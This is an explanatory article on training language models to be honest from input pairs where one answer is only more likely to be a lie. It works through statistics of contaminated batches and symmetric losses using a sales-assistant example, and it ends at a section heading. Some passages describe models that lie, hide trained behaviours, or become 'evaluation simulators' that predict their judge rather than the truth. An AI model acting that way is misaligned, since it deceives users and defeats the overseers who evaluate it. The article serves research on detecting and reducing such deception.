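# Training AI honesty from pairs in which one answer is only more likely to be a lie

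## The proposal to train honesty from pairs without known lies

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it by showing it examples or rewarding its answers, and a procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that similar answers become more likely. A model is honest when its statements match what it represents as true. For most questions, nobody can reliably mark which answers are lies, which limits how far developers can train for honesty by collecting many answers and penalising the lies.

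A trainer who cannot tell whether a given answer is a lie may still be able to build two inputs such that the model is more likely to lie on one than on the other. In a short post on the forum LessWrong titled *Can we train models to be honest without any examples of dishonesty?*, the AI safety researcher Florian Dietz asked whether a reward based on that comparison alone could make a model more honest.

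### Lies and honest mistakes

Suppose a shop uses a language model as a sales assistant, and a customer asks whether a certain washing machine is reliable. The assistant's input includes the shop's product notes, which list a pump that often fails. If the assistant replies that the machine has no known faults, it lies, because it makes a statement that it represents as false. If the notes don't mention the pump problem, the same reply misleads the customer just as much, but it is an honest mistake.

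This definition does not depend on intent. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of lie detection, has the same target, which it calls "knowing falsehood", and sets aside both deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. An assistant that replies only that the machine is the shop's best seller has therefore misled the customer without lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a slightly stricter definition, under which the statement must also be false in fact.

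Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put the difference between honesty and truthfulness into mathematical form. Let Y be the fact in question, here the state of the pump. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the model's own picture of the world, given what the model has observed:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations), for every alternative y′,

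where P is the model's probability and not the true one. An honest answer can thus be wrong. Honesty is also the more reasonable demand, since a model with limited knowledge can always report its best guess but cannot always be right.

### Why lies are hard to label

To label the assistant's reply as a lie, a labeller needs to know whether the pump is faulty and whether the model represents it as faulty. A mechanic can determine whether the pump is faulty. But for many questions that matter more, such as whether a long computer program contains a subtle flaw, the labeller may be unable to establish the truth.

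It is harder to establish what the model believes, even for someone who knows the truth. *Telling FIBS* concedes that there is no general way to tell whether a model believes something, so it relies on working criteria. One criterion is that the model predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without having absorbed the statement.

Asking a model what it believes is often enough to find out, provided that its answers stay consistent when the question is rephrased. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that questioning is unreliable when the model is keeping up a lie, which is the case of interest. The researcher then has to infer the belief from the model's answers in other contexts, and the context may change the belief. Smith and colleagues used a standing instruction to tell Google's model Gemini that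 it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was very difficult to persuade otherwise, whereas an instruction to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They read this as a real change in what the model believed about itself, in which case the false claim was not a lie. Similarly, a prompt that praises the washing machine may change what the shop's assistant represents as true, and a glowing answer would then be an honest mistake.

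Verifying lies is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues describe, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it states is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can build verified test cases only from lies they can already detect in some setting. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to give a false answer may have come to believe it, or may produce it as a reflex.

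Researchers can get around part of this by supplying the fact themselves. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) used questions whose answers are practically unknowable, such as the weekday on which Socrates was born, and stated an answer in the prompt, so that any departure from it counted as a lie. This gives clean labels in a laboratory, but it doesn't work for questions where the experimenter has no answer to supply.

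### Judges, and models that predict them

Developers commonly replace labels with the judgement of people who read answers and mark the good ones. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using the example of a model that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect. An engineer marks the training examples, all of them correctly. The model can fit these marks perfectly either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. The two approaches give different results only later, on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

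Friedl and colleagues call a model that predicts its judge an evaluation simulator, and they prove two theorems about it. First, if the judge makes mistakes during training and the pattern of mistakes is learnable, then every model that earns the highest possible reward in every situation is an evaluation simulator, because an honest model would lose reward wherever the judge errs. Second, if the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that does not favour any one of several equally capable models may still produce the simulator. The second theorem establishes only that this risk exists. It does not give the odds of ending up with a simulator, and real training procedures do favour some solutions over others.

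Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, worked on the same problem in 2021 and proposed several remedies. The one closest to Dietz's idea is to stop training the model to imitate human answers and instead train it on pairs of its own answers, using a pair only when the judge is confident that one answer is better. In a comment under *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he restates this as learning when one answer is "unambiguously worse" than another and updating the model only against such answers. The aim is to avoid penalising an honest answer because the judge wrongly preferred the other one. A judge who has seen the broken pump can safely rank "the pump often fails" above "no known faults", but should skip a pair of answers that differ only on how long the drum bearings will last.

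Christiano conceded in that comment that the idea still had many problems. Evan Hubinger, who worked with him on the wider proposal, described more of them in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The main limitation here is that someone must still read the answers and know enough to be confident about which is better. Christiano's rule discards the pair if no judge can tell.

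### Dietz's two requirements

Dietz's comparison needs no judge. The trainer's knowledge comes from the way the inputs were built, before the model has written anything, and it is only a matter of probability. Dietz's post speaks of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, but the idea applies equally to answers. He sets two requirements for a training method:

1. If both members of a pair are honest, or both are lies, the rewards should cancel, so that training does no harm.
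2. If one member is honest and the other is a lie, the construction of the pair should give a good guess as to which is which, so that training pushes towards honesty on average.

The trainer would never learn whether any particular answer was honest.

As a mechanism, Dietz suggests taking two inputs that are identical except for a small hint towards dishonesty, running the model on one of them, and pretending that the other produced the same output. One of the two input-output pairs is then more likely to be honest, and an update rewards the difference between them. He gives no formula, and it is not obvious what the difference is when both outputs are the same text. *Split Personality Training*, a later paper by Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), takes a different approach and trains a separate "honest persona" that is switched on after the main model has answered.

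### The pair in numbers

In the more natural version of the idea, the model answers both inputs. In the shop example, the honest-leaning input is the product notes and the customer's question. The lie-leaning input adds a sentence saying that the shop badly needs this sale. The relative label marks the answer to the honest-leaning input as the one more likely to be honest. The label depends only on how the trainer built the pair, and nobody inspects the answers.

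The lie rate is the share of answers to one kind of input that are lies. It is a for honest-leaning inputs and b for lie-leaning inputs, and the gap is b − a. Suppose the assistant lies in 10% of its answers without the hint and in 30% with it, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the two answers in a pair are independent, 100 pairs will on average divide as follows.

| Answer to honest-leaning input | Answer to lie-leaning input | Pairs in 100 |
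|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 63 |
| Lie | Lie | 3 |
| Honest | Lie | 27 |
| Lie | Honest | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last row are reversed pairs, in which the honest-leaning input drew the lie and the lie-leaning input drew the honest answer. The relative label is wrong for these pairs. It is right for 27 pairs, which is 20 more than the number of reversed pairs and equals the gap, b − a. This surplus always equals b − a, whether or not the answers are independent, because a pair with two lies adds equally to a and b and so cancels in the subtraction.

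Dietz's cancellation requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because the trainer cannot tell which 66 pairs have answers that agree. The trainer therefore has to treat every pair alike, for instance giving +1 to the answer from the honest-leaning input and −1 to the other. In a pair of two honest answers, the rewards for honesty, +1 and −1, then sum to zero. Rewards for any other feature that separates the answers do not cancel. If the sentence about the sale also makes the assistant wordier, all 100 pairs reward brevity, while honesty has a surplus of only 20. Wordiness would then be a shortcut, a feature other than honesty that separates the two answers and that training can pick up instead. This danger remains without a human judge, because the lemma behind the theorems of Friedl and colleagues covers any training setting in which two different goals earn the same reward, and a badly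 built pair creates such a setting.

It therefore matters a lot that the two prompts differ only in temptation. *How to Catch an AI Liar* contains a washing-machine scenario much like this one, but in its deceptive prompt the machine is faulty and the assistant gets a high reward for a sale, while in its normal prompt the machine works fine and there is no reward. "Yes, it is reliable" would be a lie under the first prompt and honest under the second, so the prompts cannot serve as the kind of pair Dietz has in mind. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) comes closer. A buyer questions a model about a product's drawback over three rounds, and the experimenters vary the sales pressure through 20 seller personas, from "sell at all costs" to one that values long-term customer relationships. A persona can still change tone along with temptation, so shortcuts remain possible.

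### How a trainer could use the pairs

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest training method. The trainer supplies an input and a finished answer, and training raises the probability that the model will write that answer, word by word. Cooney and colleagues used it to build their own test models. They wrote an instruction describing a hidden behaviour, generated about 2,000 questions, and collected a model's answers under the instruction. After another model lightly edited the answers, they removed the instruction and fine-tuned on the questions and edited answers, so that the model showed the behaviour without being told to. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every answer it is given, so a trainer who fine-tuned the sales assistant on its answers to honest-leaning inputs would also train it to imitate the 10% that are lies.

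A reward model is a scorer: a model that reads an input and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually fit it to comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the standard formula for the probability that A is the better one is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible. Only the difference between the scores matters. With relative labels, the answer to the honest-leaning input counts as the winner in every pair, so each reversed pair enters the data as a wrong comparison.

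In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores them. The scores are usually turned into weight changes with the policy gradient. For each answer, the weights move in the direction that makes the answer more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. If the reward is below the baseline, they move the opposite way. Dietz's language of rewards and update steps fits this method best, but his cancellation requirement is ambiguous here because it could apply to the rewards or to the weight changes. Rewards of +1 and −1 sum to zero, but the weight changes cancel only if making each answer more probable would move the weights in the same direction, which is generally not the case for differently worded answers to different inputs.

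Preference optimisation trains on pairs without a separate scorer. Its common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a chosen and a rejected answer and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting far. DPO normally assumes that both answers respond to the same input, but in the shop they respond to different inputs, so the trainer has to decide which input to show. Showing the input with the sales hint for both answers would train the assistant in the situation where it lies more often, but it wrote the chosen answer when the hint was absent.

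## Two batches of answers with different shares of lies

A trainer can avoid choosing which input to show by first training a scorer that is never given the sales hint. The scorer takes the product notes, the customer's question and the assistant's answer, and returns a number that should be higher for honest answers than for lies. To train it, the trainer puts all answers to honest-leaning inputs in one batch and all answers to lie-leaning inputs in another, ignoring which answers were paired. In the shop example, 10% of the honest-leaning batch and 30% of the lie-leaning batch are lies.

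Statisticians call this problem learning from mutually contaminated distributions. Two samples contain the same two classes in different proportions, and no pure sample of either class is available. The main results come from work on images, emails and particle collisions, which did not test honesty. Whether they carry over to lies depends mostly on one assumption.

### The assumption and the identity

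The assumption is that honest answers look alike in both batches, and that lies look alike in both batches. The sales hint may change how often the assistant lies, but not what its lies or its honest answers are like. Let p_H(x) be the probability of the answer x among honest answers, and p_L(x) its probability among lies. The two batches then have the distributions

honest-leaning: (1 − a) p_H(x) + a p_L(x)

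lie-leaning: (1 − b) p_H(x) + b p_L(x).

Now take any scorer, and let m_H be its average score on honest answers and m_L its average score on lies. Its average is (1 − a) m_H + a m_L on the honest-leaning batch and (1 − b) m_H + b m_L on the lie-leaning batch. Subtracting the second from the first gives

difference between the batches = (b − a)(m_H − m_L).

The difference between the two batches' average scores equals the gap in their shares of lies times the difference between the average scores of honest answers and lies. Suppose a scorer averages 0.8 on honest answers and 0.3 on lies, a difference of 0.5. If the gap in shares is 0.2, the batch averages differ by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, with 0.75 for the honest-leaning batch and 0.65 for the lie-leaning one. The trainer can measure this difference without identifying any lies. Features unrelated to honesty have the same average in both batches.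 For example, if lies are on average as long as honest answers, the two batches have the same average length.

This is relevant to the cancellation requirement in *Can we train models to be honest without any examples of dishonesty?*. Suppose training increases the honest-leaning answer's score minus the lie-leaning answer's score. If both answers are honest, both are random draws from p_H, so the difference is zero on average. The same holds for two lies. Of 100 pairs, the 27 in the right order contribute 0.5 each on average, the 7 reversed pairs contribute −0.5 each, and the 66 tied pairs contribute zero. The total is 10, or 0.10 per pair, as before.

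However, the requirement holds only in expectation. One honest answer may score 0.9 and the other 0.7, and training on that pair favours whatever distinguishes them, perhaps politeness. These effects go in random directions, so they cancel over many pairs. In a small dataset they don't cancel fully, and there are many of them because two thirds of the pairs are tied.

The identity fails if the hint also changes the style of honest answers. Honest answers make up 70% of the lie-leaning batch, so a shift in their average score has a weight of 0.7, compared with 0.2 for honesty.

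### Accuracy measured on batch labels

A common measure of a scorer is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly drawn honest answer scores higher than a randomly drawn lie, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1.

Suppose the shop's scorer has a true AUC of 0.90. The trainer can't measure that without known lies, but can measure how often an answer from the honest-leaning batch outscores one from the lie-leaning batch. If the trainer draws the two answers independently, this happens in 90% of the correctly ordered pairs, 10% of the reversed pairs and half of the tied pairs:

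0.27 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.10 + 0.66 × 0.50 = 0.58.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the general relation, which in terms of the gap is

AUC on batch labels = gap × true AUC + (1 − gap)/2.

Even a perfect scorer would reach only 0.60 in the shop, so a result that looks poor may be close to the best possible. If one scorer has a higher AUC than another on batch labels, it also has a higher true AUC, so a trainer can compare scorers and tune their settings without knowing whether any particular answer is a lie. But the trainer can't convert the 0.58 into a true AUC without knowing the gap between the batches' shares of lies. At a gap of 20 percentage points it corresponds to 0.90, and at a gap of 50 points to only 0.66.

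Menon and colleagues proved the same relation for balanced error, which is the average of the share of honest answers that a detector flags as lies and the share of lies that it misses. Suppose a detector flags 10% of honest answers and misses 20% of lies, for a balanced error of 15%. It will flag 17% of the honest-leaning batch and fail to flag 69% of the lie-leaning batch. These two rates average 43%, which equals 0.2 × 15% + 40%. A weighted sum of the two error rates has this property only if the weights are equal. The ordinary error rate weights them by how common honest answers and lies are, so minimising it on batch labels can produce the wrong detector.

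To test the theory, Menon and colleagues flipped some of the labels in standard datasets and trained small neural networks without supplying the flip rates. Flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other lowered the AUC of a spam classifier from 97.5% to 95.1%. On handwritten digits, the AUC fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

### The data that a small gap costs

In the shop, the AUC exceeds chance by 0.40 on known lies and by 0.08 on batch labels, one fifth as much. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the trainer needs about 25 times as many answers to see the effect equally clearly. A scorer's AUC is two standard errors above chance with about four honest answers and four lies if the labels are known, and with about 100 answers per batch if they are not. In general, the number of answers needed grows as one over the square of the gap between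 the batches' shares of lies.

| Gap (percentage points) | AUC on batch labels if the true AUC is 0.90 | Answers needed, relative to known labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 400 |

The same square appears in the theory of training a scorer, not just checking one. Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, study methods that correct the loss, the penalty that training minimises, so that its average on contaminated data equals its average on clean data. Their bound on the error grows with the size of the corrected loss and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) proves that the corrected loss is at most the original divided by the gap, or five times the original in the shop example. Offsetting that factor in the error bound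 takes 25 times as much data. These are upper bounds, so another method might need less.

Van Rooyen and Williamson also derive a rule for buying data, which is to start with the kind that has the lowest price multiplied by the squared size of its corrected loss. By that rule, batch-labelled answers at a 20-point gap are the better purchase if each costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as an answer with a known label. Answers from a language model are cheap and known lies are scarce, so needing 25 times as many answers is probably acceptable. A stronger hint would reduce that number, since doubling the gap cuts the data needed to a quarter, but it is also more likely to change how the honest answers read.

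### Recovering the ranking

Particle physicists have a similar problem. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, narrow sprays of particles that each start from either a quark or a gluon. Real jets come without labels, and simulated jets are unreliable in some details that a classifier would use. But physicists can select two kinds of collision, one of which yields a larger share of quark jets. In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) proposed training an ordinary classifier to tell apart jets from the two kinds of collision, then using it unchanged to tell quark jets from gluon jets.

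They proved that the best classifier for the first task is also the best for the second. Applied to lies, the argument runs as follows. Let R = p_H(x)/p_L(x), the number of times more probable an answer is among honest answers than among lies. By a standard theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no scorer separates honest answers from lies better than one that ranks answers by R. The best scorer for separating the batches ranks them by the corresponding ratio for the batches,

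((1 − a)R + a) / ((1 − b)R + b).

As long as b is greater than a, this ratio rises whenever R rises, so the two rank answers in the same order. Mixing does narrow the range of values. In the shop, the batch ratio is 0.33 for an answer that only a liar would give, 1 for an answer equally common among lies and honest answers, and 1.29 for an answer that no liar would give.

Metodiev and colleagues tested the method on simulated jets that they had mixed themselves, so they knew each jet's true label. They trained a small network on 150,000 jets from two samples, one with 80% quark jets and one with 20%, and it did about as well as one trained on correct labels. The gap between those proportions was 60 points, three times the shop's. In a simpler experiment with a single measurement per example, the method did poorly when there were few examples or the two proportions were close.

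They also name the main weakness of their test. In real collisions, quark jets from different kinds of events are not quite the same, because the rest of the event affects them. An honest answer written under sales pressure may likewise differ from one written without it.

The ranking also depends on the trainer being right about which batch contains more lies. If the hint makes the assistant more cautious, so that it lies less often, the same procedure reverses the ranking and the scorer will reward lies. The trainer can't detect this from the batches, because the formulas work equally well with the names "honest" and "lie" exchanged. Dietz's relative knowledge is therefore indispensable for establishing the sign of the gap between the two shares of lies. The size of the gap affects how much data the trainer needs, but not the ranking itself.

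### Lie rates and cut-offs

The trainer can't determine the lie rates, however many answers they collect. Suppose honest answers in general looked exactly like the shop's honest-leaning batch, including the tenth of it that are really lies. The honest-leaning batch would then contain no lies, and the lie-leaning batch would contain 22%. These rates fit the two batches exactly as well as the true rates of 10% and 30%.

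With an extra assumption, the trainer can work out both shares of lies, a and b. Menon and colleagues assume that some answers are certainly honest and others are certainly lies, even if most are ambiguous. The trainer then fits a scorer that estimates the probability that an answer came from the honest-leaning batch. If the batches are the same size, this probability is a/(a + b) for a certain lie, which is 25% in the shop example, and (1 − a)/(2 − a − b) for a certainly honest answer, which is 56.25%. These are the lowest and highest values the scorer should ever give, and solving the two equations gives a = 10% and b = 30%. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) proved that conditions of this kind determine a unique pair of pure classes, which they describe as the result of removing as much noise as possible.

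For the washing machine, the assumption looks reasonable. The scorer can read in the notes that the pump often fails, and so can tell that "no known faults" is a lie and "the pump often fails" is honest. The assumption is much less safe where a lie can pass for an honest answer. If half of the assistant's lies were indistinguishable from its honest answers, the same equations would count those lies as honest and return lie rates of 5% and 15%, half the true rates.

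Estimating the extremes is also hard in practice. In the label-flipping experiments, the estimated flip rates were only slightly biased when few labels were wrong, but they varied more as the true rates rose. When the classes are the same size, a 20-point gap corresponds to flipping 40% of the labels in each class, which is near the top of the range that Menon and colleagues tried.

Without the lie rates, the trainer also lacks most of the information needed to choose a cut-off, the score below which a detector flags an answer. The trainer can still flag every answer that is more probable in the lie-leaning batch than in the honest-leaning batch. These are exactly the answers that are more common among lies than among honest answers, and flagging them minimises the balanced error. But this cut-off does not account for how rare lies are. It would flag an answer that is twice as common among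 lies as among honest answers, even though 82% of such answers in the honest-leaning batch are honest. A trainer who wants the fewest mistakes overall, or wants to flag at most 1% of honest answers, needs more information.

The physicists' solution is a small additional pair of samples in which the proportions are known. Suppose the trainer has two such samples, with 10% and 30% lies, and the detector flags 17% of one and 31% of the other. If u is the share of honest answers that it flags and v the share of lies, then

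0.9u + 0.1v = 0.17 and 0.7u + 0.3v = 0.31,

which gives u = 10% and v = 80%. For lies, the samples would probably have to come from laboratory questions where the experimenter supplies the fact, and a model's lies about Socrates's birthday may not resemble its lies to customers.

Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, worked out what is possible when the rates are known. They proved that one unlabelled batch is not enough to estimate the ordinary error rate of an arbitrary classifier, but that two batches with different proportions are. The trainer must know three numbers: the lie rate in each batch and the lie rate where the detector will be used. If that last rate is 20%, their formula for the shop reduces to

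error = 1.9 × (share flagged in the honest-leaning batch) − 1.3 × (share flagged in the lie-leaning batch) + 0.2.

With 17% and 31% flagged, the estimate is 12%, which is correct because the detector errs on 10% of the honest answers and 20% of the lies. Training a classifier to minimise this estimate is consistent, meaning that the classifier approaches the best available rule as the data grow without limit. Feng, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, later obtained an estimator for pairs as a special case of the formula, and *Reduction of Supervision for Biomedical Knowledge Discovery* (2025) includes it among its methods for biomedical text.

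In experiments on handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues reached error rates of 2.3%, 3.0% and 4.2% as the gap between the two batches shrank from 80 to 60 to 40 points. Misstating the batch proportions by up to 20% of their value changed the 4.2% error rate by no more than 0.05 points. A rough guess at the lie rates may therefore be enough for training, at least when the gap is wider than the shop's.

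### Choosing a loss that cancels

The identity concerns average scores, but most training methods minimise a loss that is not simply the score. Reward models are usually trained with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^−z), where z is the margin by which the scorer agrees with the label (in a pair, the winner's score minus the loser's). When the label is wrong, training applies the penalty for −z instead of the penalty for z.

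Some losses are symmetric: the penalties for z and −z always add up to the same constant K. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). With such a loss, the penalty for a wrong label is K minus the penalty for the right one, so each wrong label cancels a right one and leaves only a constant behind. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved that for any symmetric loss

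loss on batch labels = gap × true loss + K(1 − gap)/2,

both for ranking pairs and for balanced error. The scorer that minimises one side therefore minimises the other. Tied pairs also add only a constant on average, so a symmetric loss meets Dietz's cancellation requirement for the whole training objective. With the logistic loss, the penalties for z and −z add up to more as the scores move apart. Tied pairs then penalise any spread of scores among honest answers or among lies, and the best scorer on batch labels may not be the best one for honesty.

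One of their experiments used the same 20-point gap as the shop, with 65% positive examples in one batch and 45% in the other. They trained a small network on 500 examples from each batch and tested it on clean labels. The table gives the average AUC over 20 runs, as a percentage.

| Dataset | Sigmoid loss (symmetric) | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 86.0 | 79.2 |
| Waveforms | 90.9 | 82.3 |
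| Two overlapping clusters | 98.0 | 88.3 |
| Mushrooms | 97.8 | 89.0 |

When the labels were clean, the losses performed about equally well. Even at a gap this small, 1,000 weakly labelled examples can be enough for a good ranking, though these classification problems are far simpler than spotting a lie in text. The nearest application to language is in an overview, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* by Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021). It describes how to find documents on a topic, given a list of keywords and a pile of unlabelled documents, by treating the task as a two-batch problem.

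Symmetry is not enough to make a loss work well. The loss 1 − z is symmetric but has no lower limit, and it did very badly on balanced error when Charoenphakdee and colleagues used it with deeper networks on images. When a symmetric loss is applied to single answers, the best scorer indicates only which class is more likely, not how likely, so a trainer who wants to estimate the lie rates from the extreme probabilities needs a different loss for that step. The logistic loss can also work here. Metodiev and colleagues used its close relative, cross-entropy, which also leads to the right ranking if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data. The choice of loss matters most when the model or the data is limited.

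### Using the ranking to train the model

Having only a ranking of answers, without lie rates or a cut-off, handicaps a lie detector much more than a reward. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proved that a reward only needs to put every two answers in the right order. A model that maximises such a reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, has a higher average true reward than the original. If the true reward is the probability that an answer is honest, the trained model would be more honest on average.

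They also replaced the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one and proved that the resulting method tolerates wrong preference labels, even when the errors fall mostly on one side, as when a judge always prefers the answer from the more famous model. In their experiments, which included language models, the method improved models despite noisy preferences.

Their setting differs from the shop in two ways. Their theory leaves out ties, which make up 66 of the shop's 100 pairs. Ties may be harmless, since two answers drawn from the same class add only a constant to a symmetric loss on average. The harder problem is that DPO scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it, given its input, and only one of the shop's two inputs contains the hint. A separate scorer can ignore the hint, but the model in DPO cannot, so its scores may differ between the batches for reasons unrelated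 to honesty.

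## Pairs in which one member is more likely to be honest

Sorting answers into two batches discards the trainer's pairings. Feng and colleagues used the pairs directly, so their work is the closest formal match to Dietz's proposal. They wanted to train an ordinary classifier, which judges one example at a time, using only pairs in which one member is more likely to be positive than the other. One motive was privacy, since people who can't reveal a label can sometimes still compare two cases. In what follows, "positive" means honest.

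### A labeller who never reverses a pair

In their model of the data, each candidate pair consists of two answers drawn at random from a pool in which a share h is honest. A labeller who knows which answers are lies rejects the pair if only the first answer is a lie and accepts it otherwise. The accepted pairs therefore contain two honest answers, two lies, or an honest answer followed by a lie, but never the reverse.

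When 80% of the pool is honest, drawing 100 pairs gives on average 64 with two honest answers, 4 with two lies, 16 in the right order and 16 that the labeller rejects. The table scales the accepted pairs to 100 and compares them with the shop's pairs, where 80% of all answers are also honest.

| | Labeller's pairs | Shop's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 76 | 63 |
| Both lies | 5 | 3 |
| First honest, second a lie | 19 | 27 |
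| First a lie, second honest | 0 | 7 |
| Honest share of first answers | 95% | 90% |
| Honest share of second answers | 76% | 70% |

The gap between the lie rates is 19 percentage points, close to the shop's 20. But with the labeller, h alone determines both lie rates, and the gap is h(1 − h)/(1 − h(1 − h)), which is at most one third. In the shop, the lie rates are two separate numbers that depend on how strongly the hint influences the model.

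The labeller also knows every label but withholds it, whereas Dietz's trainer has no labels. Because both members of a pair come from one pool, honest answers are guaranteed to look alike in both positions, which is not guaranteed when a hint in the prompt is used.

### The unbiased risk formula

For any answer x, let ℓ_H(x) be the scorer's penalty if x is honest, and ℓ_L(x) its penalty if x is a lie. The trainer wants to minimise the risk, which is the average penalty over the pool when every answer is correctly labelled. Subtraction can replace the sets of known honest answers and known lies that the trainer would otherwise seem to need.

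Take the case of 80% honest answers. The first members are 95.2% honest answers and 4.8% lies. One fifth of the second batch amounts to 15.2 points of honest answers and 4.8 points of lies. Subtracting it from the first batch removes the lies exactly and leaves 80 points of honest answers. In the same way, subtracting four fifths of the first batch from the second removes the honest answers and leaves 20 points of lies. In general, the right fractions are 1 − h and h, so the risk is

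R = average over first members of [ℓ_H(x) − h ℓ_L(x)] + average over second members of [ℓ_L(x) − (1 − h) ℓ_H(x)].

The terms ℓ_H for first members and ℓ_L for second members are computed as if every first member were honest and every second member were a lie. The term −(1 − h) ℓ_H, taken over second members, cancels the error from lies among the first members, and the term −h ℓ_L, taken over first members, cancels the error from honest answers among the second members.

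The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over possible datasets equals the true risk. Feng and colleagues proved that minimising it is consistent, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Although a small gap requires more data, their bound does not grow as the gap narrows, because in their model the gap is small only when one class is rare, and the ordinary error rate then hardly depends on that class. If 99% of answers are honest, the gap is one percentage point, and a scorer that calls everything honest is wrong only 1% of the time, so a low error rate does not show that a scorer can find the dishonest answers.

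The trainer must also know h. With a labeller, the share of rejected pairs is h(1 − h), so the trainer can work out h if they know which class is in the majority. Nobody rejects pairs in Dietz's setting, so the trainer has to get h another way.

### Experiments with simulated comparisons

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on four image datasets with neural networks, and on four smaller datasets with linear classifiers. Three of the smaller datasets (USPS, Pendigits and Optdigits) contain handwritten digits, with even digits as the positive class. The fourth, CNAE-9, contains short descriptions of Brazilian companies. The experimenters calculated how often each class would land in the wrong batch under their model and flipped the true labels at those rates, without having people compare any examples. They also gave every method the correct class share.

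The table gives the linear classifiers' accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The first number in each cell is for training on relative labels as if they were real, and the second is for training with the unbiased formula.

| Dataset | 20% positive | 50% positive | 80% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 75 / 92 | 91 / 91 | 73 / 90 |
| Pendigits | 64 / 87 | 76 / 85 | 63 / 88 |
| Optdigits | 71 / 88 | 83 / 85 | 55 / 87 |
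| CNAE-9 | 63 / 81 | 77 / 76 | 62 / 84 |

On USPS, the correction makes a large difference when one class is more common than the other, and none when they are equally common. With 20% positives, the uncorrected classifier is less accurate than one that labels every digit negative, which would be right 80% of the time.

The main reason is that the cut-off is in the wrong place. A classifier trained on relative labels estimates the chance that an example came from the first batch. With 20% positives, this chance is 83% for a clear positive, 44% for a clear negative and 64% for an example that is equally likely to be either. The cut-off should therefore be 64%, but it is 50% by default if the relative labels are treated as ordinary class labels. This is only six points above the value for clear negatives, so small estimation errors cause many of them to be classified as positive. With equal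 classes, the three values are 67%, 33% and 50%, so the default cut-off is correct.

Ordinary classification can still work for a trainer who needs a reward, because a reward depends only on the ranking, not on the cut-off. Feng and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic for this purpose when they concluded from such results that ordinary classification cannot solve the problem.

### Why flexible networks overfit the formula

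The true risk cannot be negative, because penalties are never negative. But the formula contains subtracted terms, so on a finite dataset a flexible network can push the estimated risk below zero. With the usual logistic loss, if the network raises a first member's score without limit, ℓ_H falls towards zero, ℓ_L grows without limit, and ℓ_H − h ℓ_L falls towards minus infinity. Unlike a linear classifier, a large network can do this for every training example separately by memorising which batch each answer came from, and it then learns little about honesty.

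Feng and colleagues used a repair that Lu and others had developed for two batches. The terms with ℓ_H estimate the total penalty on honest answers, and the terms with ℓ_L estimate the total penalty on lies. The true totals can't be negative, so the two versions of the repair replace a negative estimate with either its absolute value or zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with classes of equal size, the unrepaired formula reached 63% accuracy and the two repaired versions reached 71% and 75%.

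Their best method there, at 80%, instead trains only on the examples that look most reliable. With 80% honest answers, these would be the top-scoring 95% of first members and the lowest-scoring 24% of second members. The method also keeps the network close to a running average of its earlier versions, which makes the selection more stable.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference*, later retested the same methods with neural networks on all eight of their datasets and got worse results. On USPS with equal classes, the unrepaired formula reached 67% accuracy, compared with 91% for the earlier linear classifier, though the experiments differed in other ways too. With 20% positives, both repaired versions scored 80% on every dataset, the same as calling everything negative. A scorer built from a language model is far more flexible than any of these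 networks, so it will probably have the same trouble.

### Reversed pairs that occur at random

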